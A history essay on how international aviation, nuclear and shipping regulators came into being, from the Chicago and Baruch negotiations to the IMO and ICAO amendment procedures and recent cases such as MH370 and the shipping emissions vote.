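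Five years after the Picardy collision, an international rule dealt more directly with what had gone wrong. *Aerial Traffic*, an April 1927 cable from London in Papers Past, reports that 22 nations had agreed that pilots following canals and railways should keep them on the left, about 300 metres away. Two pilots following the same railway in opposite directions would then pass on opposite sides of it. The cable does not mention the collision, and any link to it is a guess. According to *Wonders of World Aviation*, a popular guide, later rules also normally required pilots to sit in the centre or on the left of the cockpit, which gave them a better chance of seeing oncoming aircraft.

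### The Chicago conference

By 1944 the war had spread long-range aircraft and airfields around the world, but the rules for flying between countries were still split between the Paris and Havana conventions. The United States invited its allies and the neutral states to Chicago, where they met from 1 November to 7 December. ICAO puts the number of nations attending at 54, although a newsreel, Footage Farm's *51 Nations At Aviation Conference* (1944), gives 51. The Soviet Union did not attend.

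Of the two main delegations, the Americans argued for "freedom in the air", under which airlines could compete for passengers on most routes. The British wanted "order in the air", with an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares. Churchill's government feared an American monopoly, according to a TIME magazine report quoted in Regroup Playbook, a newsletter on international cooperation. The fear was reasonable, since the United States was going to own most of the airliners. But Britain also had bargaining power. Shane (2019), an aviation lawyer and former American transport official, points out that a great many international destinations lay within the British Commonwealth. An American aircraft with the range to reach them still needed permission to land.

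Under the American approach, governments would have to grant each other the freedom to fly by agreement. Adolf Berle, who led the American delegation, called the air a highway given by nature to all people, but added that, unlike the sea, it was subject to the sovereignty of the nations beneath it. According to Papers Past's *Aviation Conference*, he ruled out any weakening of that sovereignty.

One dispute was about how to count passengers. Britain proposed dividing the services between two countries according to how much traffic boarded in each. Papers Past's *Air Transport* reports that the Americans objected to counting people with return tickets to America towards the British share. Suppose, for example, that 100 people a week make a round trip between New York and London, and 80 of them live in the United States. On the way out, 80 people board in New York and 20 in London, and on the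 way back the numbers are reversed. Each country has 100 boardings, so each gets half the flights, though four-fifths of the customers are American.

While the delegations were still presenting their plans, Berle suggested a possible settlement. Britain would accept a convention on technical matters and a body with only an advisory role, for the time being, on political and economic ones. The body's powers might grow later. Lord Swinton, the head of the British delegation, replied that the conference had to produce some agreement, however limited, and proposed an interim council to work on whatever it left unsettled. A report of both speeches is available on Papers Past. The delegations nevertheless spent weeks trying to reach a broader agreement. At one point correspondents saw signs of two rival blocs, one of continental European states and one of the British Empire.

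The technical subcommittees had an easier time agreeing on common standards for weather reporting, air traffic control and pilots' licences. "Gentlemen, everybody is against bad weather," Fiorello La Guardia, the mayor of New York and an American delegate, joked to reporters.

The delegates agreed to let each state choose which commercial rights to grant. Negotiators had divided these rights into five "freedoms": to fly across a country without landing, to land there for fuel or repairs, to bring passengers from home, to take passengers back home, and to carry passengers between two foreign countries along the way. The Americans wanted to attach an optional agreement on all five to the convention. Papers Past records that on 2 December the British persuaded the drafting committee to make it a separate document, which any state could sign if it wanted. Britain then announced that it would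 sign only a narrower agreement on the first two freedoms, according to the Evening Post's *20 Years' Advance* (1944). Under the main convention a scheduled airline still needed permission from every state it served, and governments settled routes and fares in bilateral treaties, such as the one Britain and the United States concluded in Bermuda in 1946.

Berle told the press that the delegates had "advanced two decades in a single month". His claim was fair on technical matters, because the Chicago Convention replaced the Paris and Havana conventions, from which its parties agreed to withdraw. This ended the split of 1928 and brought the United States under common standards for the first time.

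Delegates also signed an interim agreement so that work could begin before enough states had ratified the convention. The *Interim Agreement on International Civil Aviation* (1944), reproduced by Lawphil, set up a provisional organisation "of a technical and advisory nature", and took effect on 6 June 1945. It required the organisation's council to appoint committees on air transport, air navigation and the convention itself, which any member state could join. The United States ratified the convention in August 1946. The convention entered into force on 4 April 1947, when ICAO replaced the provisional body, with its headquarters in Canada. ICAO became a specialised agency of the United Nations later that year. The convention entered into force 28 months after it was signed, and the interim agreement covered most of that period. The shipping body approved at Geneva in 1948 had no such arrangement,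 and its convention took ten years to enter into force.

### Why governments founded ICAO

The record of the 1944 Chicago conference is mostly about commerce and sovereignty. The American invitation asked governments to "make arrangements for the immediate establishment of provisional world air routes and services", to set up an interim council that would study aviation data and recommend improvements, and to discuss a new convention. It did not mention accidents. President Roosevelt's opening message warned against letting the air become a means of domination. The longest argument was over who would carry the passengers. It was bitter because long-range aircraft had made ocean crossings commercially viable and the war had left the United States with most of those aircraft.

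Eugene Sochor, a historian of aviation politics, writes in *The Politics of International Aviation* that in one sense the Chicago conference originated in the first attempts to regulate international air travel. On this account, Chicago was a second try at what the Paris Convention had begun, and the Paris Convention resulted from the First World War and the first international airlines, so crashes prompted neither agreement.

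The popular story that crashes led to international aviation law is easier to defend as a claim about the fear of crashes. The 1919 Paris Convention's annexes on airworthiness, air traffic and licences existed largely to prevent accidents, and governments agreed on them before many accidents had happened. ICAN then had more than twenty years to revise them, and its work helped the drafters of the technical annexes to the Chicago Convention. That convention's preamble gives the "safe and orderly" development of aviation as its first purpose. The strongest evidence is that the delegates founded a permanent organisation even though they failed to agree on routes and fares. If they had cared only about commerce, they could have settled for a few bilateral treaties. The organisation worked mainly on technical matters, where almost everyone wanted safer flying.

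This is a good argument, but common standards were also good for business. An airline could hardly fly through six countries if each required a different licence and different signals. The absence of the United States from ICAN is a stronger objection. For more than twenty years the Americans could have had common safety rules by joining the Paris Convention, but they chose not to. They called their own conference when their airlines stood to gain the most from one. Safety explains a good deal about what ICAO was set up to do, but much less about why the delegations came to Chicago during a war.

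## The atomic bomb and the founding of the IAEA, 1945–1957

No accident led to the founding of the IAEA. Most people first heard of atomic energy in August 1945, when the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The bomb worked as designed and killed about 140,000 people by the end of the year. A second bomb killed about 70,000 in Nagasaki. These estimates come from David Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, which the agency published in 1997. Fischer helped negotiate the agency's founding treaty and worked there for some 25 years, so he knew the events well but was not a neutral observer.

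The treaties on ships and aircraft required governments to regulate companies, captains and pilots, none of whom wanted a crash. With the bomb, the danger came from governments themselves, and an international controller would have to keep them from building a weapon they had strong reasons to want.

Several scientists had warned of this before any bomb fell. In July 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project. In June 1945 a group of physicists working on the bomb pressed for an international agreement, because they expected an unlimited arms race without one. Neither appeal had any effect. The founders of the United Nations signed its Charter that same month, three weeks before the first test explosion, and hardly any of them knew about the bomb.

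Governments moved quickly after Hiroshima. The United States, Britain and Canada called for international controls in November 1945. The Soviet Union agreed in December to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, and the General Assembly's first resolution created it in January 1946. The historian Röhrlich finds in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence* that it is too simple to say the shock of the bombings convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several leading figures believed they could not stop it. The first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to build.

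### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

The American government needed a plan to put before the new commission. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired a committee that gave the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power authority, chaired the group, and one member was Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the design of the bomb. After seven weeks they delivered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

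The consultants first considered the plan most people had in mind, in which states would promise not to build bombs and an international agency would send inspectors to check. They unanimously concluded that it would not work. Much of the process, from mining ore to running reactors, is the same for peaceful and military purposes, so inspectors would have to judge a government's intentions. The consultants cited an estimate that a single plant enriching uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors. These inspectors would have to monitor people as well as equipment, including where scientists and probably students were working. The consultants thought that few able people would want the job and few countries would welcome so many foreigners looking into their affairs. They also thought an agency that only inspected would fall behind the technology and struggle to find factories that used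 methods unknown to it.

Their alternative started from the fact that uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, and that thorium becomes useful only with the help of uranium. The consultants called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and turning these into a weapon. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would carry out all dangerous work itself. It would own the uranium, run the enrichment plants and plutonium reactors, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do the rest under licence, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine, running small research reactors and building power stations that burned "denatured" fuel, which contained an added substance that made it unsuitable for bombs unless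 removed.

If a country opened a uranium mine under the inspection plan, the mine would be legal, and inspectors would have to follow the ore to find out what became of it. Under the Lilienthal plan, any mine that the Authority did not run would be a violation from the day it opened. Ownership would therefore make violations much easier to detect. It would also give early warning, since the consultants estimated that a state that seized the fuel of one denatured power station might need two or three years to make a few weapons from it.

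The consultants admitted that the line between safe and dangerous work would shift as the science advanced. Every kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one from a dangerous reactor that made its fuel, so the Authority would produce about half of the world's atomic power. Because the Authority's plants would have to be in some country's territory, the consultants wanted to spread them out so that no country would gain too much by seizing those within its borders.

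Under the plan, the United States would hand over its knowledge and facilities in stages, ending with the construction of the bomb. The plan did not specify when the United States would stop making bombs. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a well-equipped country's five-year weapons programme by up to a year.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented the American proposal to the commission on 14 June 1946. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech. He kept most of the consultants' scheme, including the Authority, but added penalties. The treaty would fix them in advance for five offences:

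- possessing or using a bomb illegally
- possessing or separating material suitable for a bomb illegally
- seizing one of the Authority's plants
- interfering with its work
- running a dangerous project without its licence

Under the Charter, any of the five great powers could veto a punishment in the Security Council. Baruch wanted no veto to protect states that broke this agreement. He argued that a country that seized one of the Authority's production plants might have a bomb within twelve months, and that long debates would use up the warning time. According to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, the delegates received the speech warmly, but many privately called the veto clause unrealistic. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working and the punishments were in place.

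Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of it taking effect. The commission would work out controls only after that. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs, so this plan would have disarmed it before anyone could check on the Soviet Union. Baruch's plan would have preserved the American monopoly until the controls were ready, and the Americans would have had a large say in when they were good enough.

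On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted its first report, which included the ban on vetoes. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and Gromyko again objected that the plan violated the Charter (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The commission answered to the Security Council, a condition the Americans and British had accepted in Moscow a year earlier. Gromyko could therefore let the vote pass and block the plan in the Council, where his country had a veto.

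In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed a system of reports and inspections for national nuclear programmes, including its own and the American one. The United States and its allies found it inadequate. The commission held some 200 sessions and ended its work in 1949 without an agreement.

The two governments openly disputed the veto and the order of events, but both had also limited their room to compromise. Within weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a Soviet bomb. In July 1946, while the commission was debating Baruch's plan, the US Congress passed the McMahon Act, which forbade sharing information on the industrial use of atomic energy until effective safeguards existed. The United States, Britain and Canada were also buying up almost all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc to control the supply themselves, although Baruch's plan called for international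 control of raw materials.

### What had changed by 1953

The American monopoly ended in 1949 with the first Soviet test. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, had thought the Soviets might need as long as twenty years. Two of the government's scientific advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had expected the American and British lead to last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and they were about right. Britain tested a bomb in October 1952. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a strengthened fission bomb, which the Americans took for a hydrogen bomb. The Soviets tested their first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

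These events made the 1946 plan unworkable. An authority that owned all dangerous material had to know where it was, and by 1953 each side could have hidden a stock that no inspector would find. Both countries had new leaders that year, as Dwight Eisenhower became president in January and Stalin died in March, but Eisenhower's officials thought further talk of nuclear disarmament was pointless.

American secrecy was also costing American companies sales without stopping other countries from learning the technology. The Soviet Union and Britain had begun building nuclear power stations, and Norway and the Netherlands had built a research reactor together, though neither had taken part in the wartime project. The McMahon Act shut American companies out of foreign trade, and they feared losing markets to the British and the Canadians.

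### Atoms for Peace

A panel chaired by Oppenheimer had advised the government to tell the public frankly how dangerous the arms race was. Eisenhower's speechwriter turned this advice into speech drafts so bleak that the president's staff looked for something more hopeful to add. In September 1953 Eisenhower had the idea of a common pool of nuclear material, and on 8 December he presented it to the UN General Assembly.

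Under Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" proposal, the nuclear powers would give uranium and other nuclear material from their stocks to a new international agency, which would store and guard it and supply it to other countries for peaceful uses. Eisenhower saw this as a first step towards disarmament, because if both sides kept contributing, neither would have enough material left for a decisive attack. He added that the plan could begin without a complete system of worldwide inspection, the issue on which Baruch's plan had failed.

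The pool never led to disarmament. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and promised to match what others gave, but the Soviet Union pledged only 50 kilograms and Britain 20. During Eisenhower's presidency, the American arsenal grew from about 1,200 warheads to 18,700 and the Soviet one from 50 to 1,700. Fischer calls the idea a technical fix that could not make governments disarm before they had decided to.

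The proposal was also, in Röhrlich's account, a bid for leadership and an attempt to make nuclear technology look legitimate despite its risks, by drawing attention away from its military side.

Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, made the more practical objection that the plan would spread material suitable for weapons around the world. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, doubted this, and his adviser Gerard Smith had to explain to him that Molotov was better informed. Smith recalled that when the Soviets asked how the Americans would prevent the spread, the best available answer was that "ways could be found".

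The Americans devised an exchange in which a country could get a reactor, fuel or training through the agency if it promised not to use the help for any military purpose and let inspectors check. This gave governments a reason to accept inspection, which the 1946 plan had tried to impose on everyone. But it worked only with countries that needed the agency's help and could not get the same things elsewhere with fewer conditions.

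In 1956 an American task force estimated that watching one chemical plant of moderate size would take 40 full-time inspectors, and some officials doubted that effective safeguards were possible. John Hall, who headed the international division of the US Atomic Energy Commission, considered whether the country should therefore abandon the programme. He concluded that it should not, because other suppliers would take over the market and care less about the risk.

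### Negotiating the Statute

The Soviet Union at first insisted that states ban nuclear weapons before anything else. The United States announced in May 1954 that it would go ahead regardless, and by early 1955 it was drafting a statute with seven other countries, including the uranium producers Australia, Belgium, Canada and South Africa. In July 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to join the talks.

The following month some 1,500 delegates met in Geneva for the first large scientific conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The mood was euphoric. The conference's president, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, predicted that scientists would master fusion power within twenty years. France published its method for extracting plutonium from spent fuel, which had been secret until then. The conference increased governments' enthusiasm for the agency but also made it easier for them to do without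 it.

A group of twelve countries, now including the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil, finished the draft between February and April 1956. Eighty-two states met in New York that September to settle the text. According to the IAEA's *Statute*, the conference approved it on 23 October 1956 and it entered into force on 29 July 1957. *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957) reports that every participating state supported the text and that 70 signed it three days after its approval. Ratification took nine months, compared with ten years for the shipping body's treaty. As in aviation, a preparatory commission worked in the meantime. The agency held its first General Conference in Vienna in October 1957.

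### What Article XII allowed, and who resisted

Article XII of the Statute gave the agency strong safeguards powers on paper. The agency could examine the design of a nuclear plant before approving it, require records and reports, and approve how a country reprocessed spent fuel. It could require the country to deposit with it any plutonium its reactors did not need. Its inspectors would have access "at all times to all places and data" and to anyone who worked with the material under safeguards. If they found a breach, the Board of Governors could order the country to comply. The Board had to report the breach to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly, and could impose certain sanctions itself.

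The agency's safeguards applied only to projects it had assisted or arrangements that states had asked it to watch. A member state that asked for nothing had only one legal duty, to pay its share of the budget. Suppliers did not have to send their exports through the agency or attach its safeguards to them. Article II of the agency's statute commits it to prevent military use of its help only "so far as it is able".

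India resisted inspection most openly. It wanted to leave safeguards out of the talks until the agency was ready to make agreements with individual governments, and it opposed safeguards on natural uranium, which it planned to use in its own reactor. Bhabha, who represented India, objected that the plutonium clause would let "23 gentlemen in Vienna", the future Board, dominate the countries that received help. India also objected that safeguards would follow the material through every later use, so a country that accepted help at the start would never be free of them. Several other developing countries compared the system to colonialism.

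France shared India's objection to safeguards on raw uranium, partly out of resentment at American efforts to keep it from getting the bomb. The Soviet Union accepted strict controls in principle in 1955 but was much less supportive a year later, and it generally tried to limit the agency's budget and its powers over states. With British and Canadian support, the Americans kept most of Article XII, but India won a phrase limiting the agency's rights to matters relevant to the project concerned, and France and Switzerland found a compromise on plutonium. India, France and the Soviet Union all received seats on the Board that would decide whether a country had broken the rules.

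Thailand, apparently prompted by the United States, proposed that any state should be able to ask the agency to inspect that state's nuclear activities. Some delegates thought this naive, since no sensible government would ask to be inspected. The conference accepted the proposal anyway, and a committee did not bother to work out who would pay for the inspections. The clause later became a legal basis for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

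About two weeks after the conference approved the Statute, the Suez crisis led the prime minister, Guy Mollet, to press ahead with a French bomb, which he had opposed. According to the French writer Pierre Pean, Mollet and the chief of the general staff agreed on the night of 5 November 1956 that France must give Israel the means to build its own bomb. Fischer dates France's decision to supply the Israeli reactor at Dimona to this time. The Statute would not have required France to involve the agency in such a deal.

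### The powers of 1946 and 1957 compared

| Power | Sought in 1946 | Granted in 1957 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns or manages them | Governments and companies keep them |
| Uranium | The Authority takes control of world supplies | The agency receives what members offer |
| Other nuclear work | The Authority licenses it | No licensing power |
| Inspection | Access everywhere, including searches for secret mines | Access to assisted projects and to activities that states submit |
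| Plutonium | The Authority produces and owns it | The agency approves reprocessing and can call in any surplus |
| Research on explosives | The Authority alone does it | No role |
| Existing bombs | The United States gives them up once control works | No power over them |
| Penalties | The treaty fixes them, and no state can veto them | The agency can impose some sanctions, but the veto still applies in the Security Council |

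The two plans are most alike on plutonium and differ most in which countries they cover. The 1946 plan would have applied to every country that joined, including the great powers. Baruch had mocked "narrow sovereignty" as a new name for isolationism, but a text of the Statute held by the National Security Archive requires the agency to respect the sovereign rights of states.

Even the exchange of help for inspection soon became much less effective, because states got the same help elsewhere. Many members of the US Congress preferred to deal with other countries directly, to control who received American material and keep it from the Soviet bloc. By the end of 1959 the United States had made such agreements with 42 countries, generally with American inspections. The Soviet Union asked its customers only for a promise of peaceful use and the return of spent fuel. Most of the American agreements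 provided for the agency to take over the inspections eventually, so it was through these agreements that the agency later came to do the work its founders had planned.

Reactor accidents had little influence on the IAEA's Statute. The agency could set safety standards and require them in its own projects, but governments gave it a larger role in safety only after accidents, above all Chernobyl in 1986. The United Nations set up a separate committee in 1955 to study the effects of radiation, because of concern about fallout from weapons tests.

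### Could the 1946 plan have worked?

Fischer thinks neither Stalin nor the rulers of many other countries would ever have given an international body so much power. The timing supports him, since Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, months before anyone offered him a plan for international control. According to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Soviet documents show that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible, or even desirable.

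Other scholars think the opportunity was real. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history. In one of them, Zaidi and Dafoe describe the postwar years as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race and influential Americans considered giving up their country's nuclear monopoly. They attribute the failure to the emerging Cold War, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. If they are right, fairer terms might have had a better chance. Oppenheimer distrusted Baruch and thought his proposals unrealistic.

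The disagreement is largely about what Stalin would have accepted from a less one-sided offer. The Soviet proposal of June 1947 is the best evidence that some agreement was possible, because it would have let inspectors into both countries' programmes. But it left the plants under national control, and the Lilienthal group had already concluded that inspection could not make such a system safe. Even if the offer was sincere, the Americans would have had to accept a form of control that their own experts had rejected.

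Fischer also lists three earlier chances to avoid the arms race: Bohr's appeal in 1944, the physicists' appeal of June 1945, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson's advice that September. Stimson wanted the United States to approach the Soviet Union directly, and warned that negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would deepen Soviet distrust. All three proposals came before Baruch's veto clause and the McMahon Act, so they faced fewer obstacles. The American government never made the offer, and Fischer questions whether Stalin, whom he calls inveterately suspicious, would have responded even then.

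## How the bodies came to make binding rules

In 1959 neither the new shipping organisation nor the IAEA could write rules that bound all its members. ICAO could already set technical standards for all its members by a vote, though any member could opt out of one. The shipping organisation took another twenty years to gain the power to make rules. This power is clearest in how a body amends rules already in force, because ships and aircraft change faster than governments can negotiate new treaties.

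### Six amendments that never took effect

The *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, 1960* (1960) was the first safety convention adopted under the new shipping organisation, and it entered into force on 26 May 1965. It could be amended in three ways. All the parties could agree, a special conference could vote, or the organisation's Maritime Safety Committee and then its Assembly could each approve a change by a two-thirds majority. Unless the parties were unanimous, governments then had to accept the amendment in writing. It took effect a year after two thirds of the parties had done so, including two thirds of the governments on the committee, so failing to reply had the same effect as refusing.

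The organisation adopted amendments in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973, but according to IMO none of them received enough acceptances. Probably few governments treated a technical change to a shipping treaty as urgent. They do not seem to have disliked the amendments, since they put all six into a new convention in 1974.

The acceptance threshold made the problem worse. The convention itself needed only 15 acceptances to enter into force, but an amendment needed acceptance by two thirds of the parties at the time. If all 45 governments that negotiated the text had joined, each amendment would have needed 30 acceptances. Under the convention, the Assembly could declare an amendment so important that a government refusing it would eventually cease to be a party. But this penalty applied only to governments that had formally declared their refusal, and only once the amendment was in force,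 so it did not affect governments that never replied.

The same thing happened to the rules on how deeply a ship may be loaded. The Assembly adopted changes to them in October 1971, and the treaty record in i-law's *1971 Amendments to the International Convention on Load Lines, 1966* still lists them as not in force.

### Tacit acceptance

The 1974 safety convention, in force from 25 May 1980, adopted tacit acceptance, which counts a party's silence on an amendment as acceptance, where it had previously counted as refusal. An amendment to most of the convention's technical rules fails only if more than one third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets together make up at least 50 per cent of the world's gross tonnage. Parties normally have two years to object, which the Maritime Safety Committee can shorten to no less than one.

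Suppose a convention has 90 parties, and after a vote 25 accept an amendment in writing, five object and 60 do not reply. The amendment fails under the 1960 procedure, which requires 60 acceptances. It passes under the 1974 procedure unless the five objectors together own half the world's shipping, because blocking it would otherwise take 31 objections.

That last condition matters because a few countries register a very large share of the world's ships. Without it, many states with small fleets could impose costs on the few with large ones. A state can also refuse to be bound by an amendment that everyone else accepts, but it must object by a deadline. Amendments to the convention's articles and to its first chapter, on surveys and certificates, still need express acceptance.

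IMO reports that amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months. Governments had put the same procedure into the 1972 collision regulations and the 1973 pollution convention (MARPOL). It suits changes that most governments support but few would get round to ratifying.

### The end of the advisory mandate

On 17 November 1977 the organisation's Assembly voted to delete the article that limited it to an advisory role, but its founding treaty had no tacit acceptance, so two thirds of the members had to accept the deletion in writing. According to the list of acceptances in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Amendments to the Convention on the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organisation* (1986), Norway was the first to accept, in the summer of 1978, followed by Britain in late 1979 and the United States in August 1980. The two-thirds threshold was reached on 10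 November 1983, when the Dominican Republic and Mozambique deposited their acceptances. Under the rules the deletion took effect twelve months later, almost seven years after the vote.

The deletion changed less than its wording implies. Under the new text, the organisation was still to "make recommendations" and draft conventions for governments to adopt. It was also to perform tasks assigned to it by other treaties, and its real power came from those tasks. By 1984 the Maritime Safety Committee had been able to amend the safety convention by tacit acceptance for four years. Every member state had belonged to the committee since 1978, which made it more representative.

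IMO's own constitution has remained slow to change. According to IMO, amendments adopted in 1991 took effect in 2008, and those adopted in 2021 to enlarge its Council are still not in force.

### The drill rule after the Costa Concordia

On 13 January 2012 the cruise ship Costa Concordia struck rocks off the Italian island of Giglio, and 32 people died. The safety convention required a muster, a drill in which passengers gather at their lifeboat stations, within 24 hours of boarding, so a ship that picked up passengers at several ports could sail with people who had not yet had one. According to the ship insurer Skuld's *Passenger ship safety drills*, some of the people aboard the Costa Concordia had not had a muster.

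| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 January 2012 | The ship strikes the rocks |
| 9 February 2012 | Cruise lines announce drills before departure, with immediate effect |
| November 2012 | IMO's Maritime Safety Committee agrees on a draft amendment |
| 21 June 2013 | The committee adopts the amendment |
| 1 July 2014 | The period for objections ends |
| 1 January 2015 | The rule enters into force |

The new rule applies to voyages on which passengers are due to spend more than 24 hours aboard. According to IMO's *Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* (2013), newly boarded passengers must muster before the ship leaves or immediately afterwards, and the crew must show them how to use a lifejacket. A safety announcement must follow every boarding, and posters or videos cannot replace it. The same resolution contained changes unrelated to the wreck, such as rescue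 drills every two months for crew members who enter enclosed spaces. Under tacit acceptance, the committee can group several such changes under one deadline.

IMO adopted the rule 17 months after the wreck, and it entered into force just under three years after the wreck. In the meantime IMO recommended the drill in a circular, and the industry's own policy was older still. In Maritime Professional's *Cruise Industry Welcomes Latest IMO Safety Recommendations* (2012), a press release, two cruise associations welcomed the draft amendment as the industry's own recommendation. The case is therefore an easy test of the procedure, because the companies that had to obey the rule had asked for it. The binding version added coverage of lines outside the associations and a standard that a port inspector could check.

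### Voting on the rules of the air

Aviation had a stronger procedure sixty years earlier. Under Article 34 of the Paris Convention, ICAN could amend any technical annex except the one on customs by three quarters of all possible votes. An amendment took effect once ICAN had notified the members, who did not have to ratify it and could not opt out. After ICAN changed the colour of the night landing signal in 1922, a government that preferred the old colour could lawfully keep it only by leaving the convention.

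In the Chicago Convention of 1944, states gave up part of this power. In Article 37 they promise to work for the highest practicable degree of uniformity in their rules, and ICAO adopts standards and recommended practices to that end. A specification is a standard if ICAO considers uniform application necessary for safety or regularity, and a recommended practice if ICAO considers it only desirable. Under Article 90, two thirds of the Council, an elected group that at first had 21 members, must vote for a new annex or an amendment. It then takes effect, usually within three months, unless a majority of all member states register disapproval. Fourteen governments could therefore set a standard for all members, with silence counted as consent. The shipping conventions adopted the same idea thirty years later.

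Article 38 weakens ICAO's standards by letting states opt out of them by giving notice. A state that finds it impracticable to comply with a standard, or that keeps a different rule of its own, must notify ICAO, within 60 days if the standard has been amended. ICAO then informs the other members. No vote is needed, and ICAO cannot reject the notice. The exception does not apply over the high seas, where Article 12 makes ICAO's rules of flight binding.

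In return, governments had much less to fear from joining. ICAO has 193 members, nearly every state in the world, compared with ICAN's 33 in 1940. The right to depart from ICAO's standards probably made membership easier to accept, especially for the Americans, who had insisted at Chicago on full sovereignty over their airspace. But it was not the only reason membership grew. The Americans also wanted access to foreign airports, and many of the later members were still colonies in 1944. Easier terms were not enough for the Soviet Union, which stayed out until 1970.

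ICAO's looser rule may also have produced more uniformity in practice. After 1947, airlines had a single set of standards with published exceptions instead of the separate Paris and Havana systems. Pilots and dispatchers can plan around an exception that a state has declared. Undeclared exceptions are more dangerous, and ICAO's rule-making procedure has no way to find them.

### Tracking aircraft after MH370

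Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared on 8 March 2014 on its way from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing with 239 people aboard. Its transponder, which identifies an aircraft to air traffic control, stopped replying within the first hour, and so did the data link that sent reports to the airline. Searchers had to estimate its path over the Indian Ocean from a few automatic exchanges with a satellite. At the time, no international standard required airlines to track their aircraft over the ocean.

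ICAO called a special meeting in Montreal that May, and the Council adopted a standard in November 2015. It requires airlines to record the position of large passenger aircraft at least every 15 minutes over oceans where air traffic control does not already receive it that often. The standard applied from November 2018, four years and eight months after the aircraft disappeared. ICAO left airlines free to choose the technology, and many aircraft already carried suitable equipment.

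An airliner at cruising speed covers more than 200 kilometres in 15 minutes, and the standard depends on equipment that was not working for most of MH370's flight. In March 2016 the Council therefore adopted a second standard, which requires new large aircraft in distress to transmit information that reveals their position at least once a minute, without any action by the crew. ICAO later postponed the starting date from January 2021 to January 2025. Aircraft already in service do not have to be refitted.

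The drill rule moved faster largely because a ship needs no new equipment to hold a drill earlier. Each body adopted its rule by vote, without a new treaty, and most of the remaining delay was time to prepare. States could still declare a difference from the Council's aviation standards, but airlines had a strong interest in following them because no company wanted to be responsible for another missing airliner.

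### Advice and agreements in nuclear technology

The IAEA never received a comparable power to legislate. Under Article III of its Statute, its safety standards bind only its own operations and the projects it assists. They are advice for every other nuclear plant, even though the upper tier uses the word "shall". Many national regulators choose to copy them into law or licences, which makes them binding on operators in those countries.

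After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments wrote separate treaties instead of making the IAEA's safety standards compulsory. They adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that September, and it took effect in October. The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994 and took effect in 1996. It commits its parties to general principles, such as keeping the regulator separate from the organisations that promote nuclear power, and to reporting their progress to one another. Its drafters deliberately left out detailed technical standards, so reactor designers follow national rules and use the IAEA's standards as a common reference.

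Safeguards do bind, but through an agreement between the agency and each state. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 requires members without nuclear weapons to conclude one. The Board of Governors can approve a stronger model text by a vote, as it did in 1997, but the text binds only states that explicitly accept it. This is much like the system for shipping before 1974. It is easier to defend for weapons, because a country gives up far more by opening its nuclear plants to foreigners than by accepting a rule about lifejackets.

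### The vote on ship emissions

Tacit acceptance shortens only the stage after governments adopt a rule, and IMO's attempt to price greenhouse gases from ships stalled before adoption. In April 2025 its Marine Environment Protection Committee approved a draft MARPOL amendment, the Net-Zero Framework, by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. According to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026), the framework would cover ships of more than 5,000 gross tons, which produce over 85 per cent of the sector's emissions.

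The framework set two limits on the emissions from a ship's fuel, one stricter than the other, and both would fall between 2028 and 2035. A ship that exceeded either limit would have to buy "remedial units", priced according to which limit it had exceeded. The money would go into a fund to reward cleaner ships and help poorer countries.

Adopting the amendment required the support of two thirds of the MARPOL parties present and voting. When they met in October 2025 to consider it, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year. The motion needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. American officials had threatened the framework's supporters with visa restrictions and port fees. Fewer than a third of IMO's 176 members had held up, without having to vote against it, a measure that the committee had approved six months earlier.

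The following September, Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* that the framework had come through another round largely intact. In November, a working group with nearly 1,400 registered participants met for five days without agreeing on a text. Most of the states that spoke still supported the April 2025 design, according to University College London's summary of the talks, reported in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). Some governments objected even to formally recognizing a summary led by Japan and Singapore.

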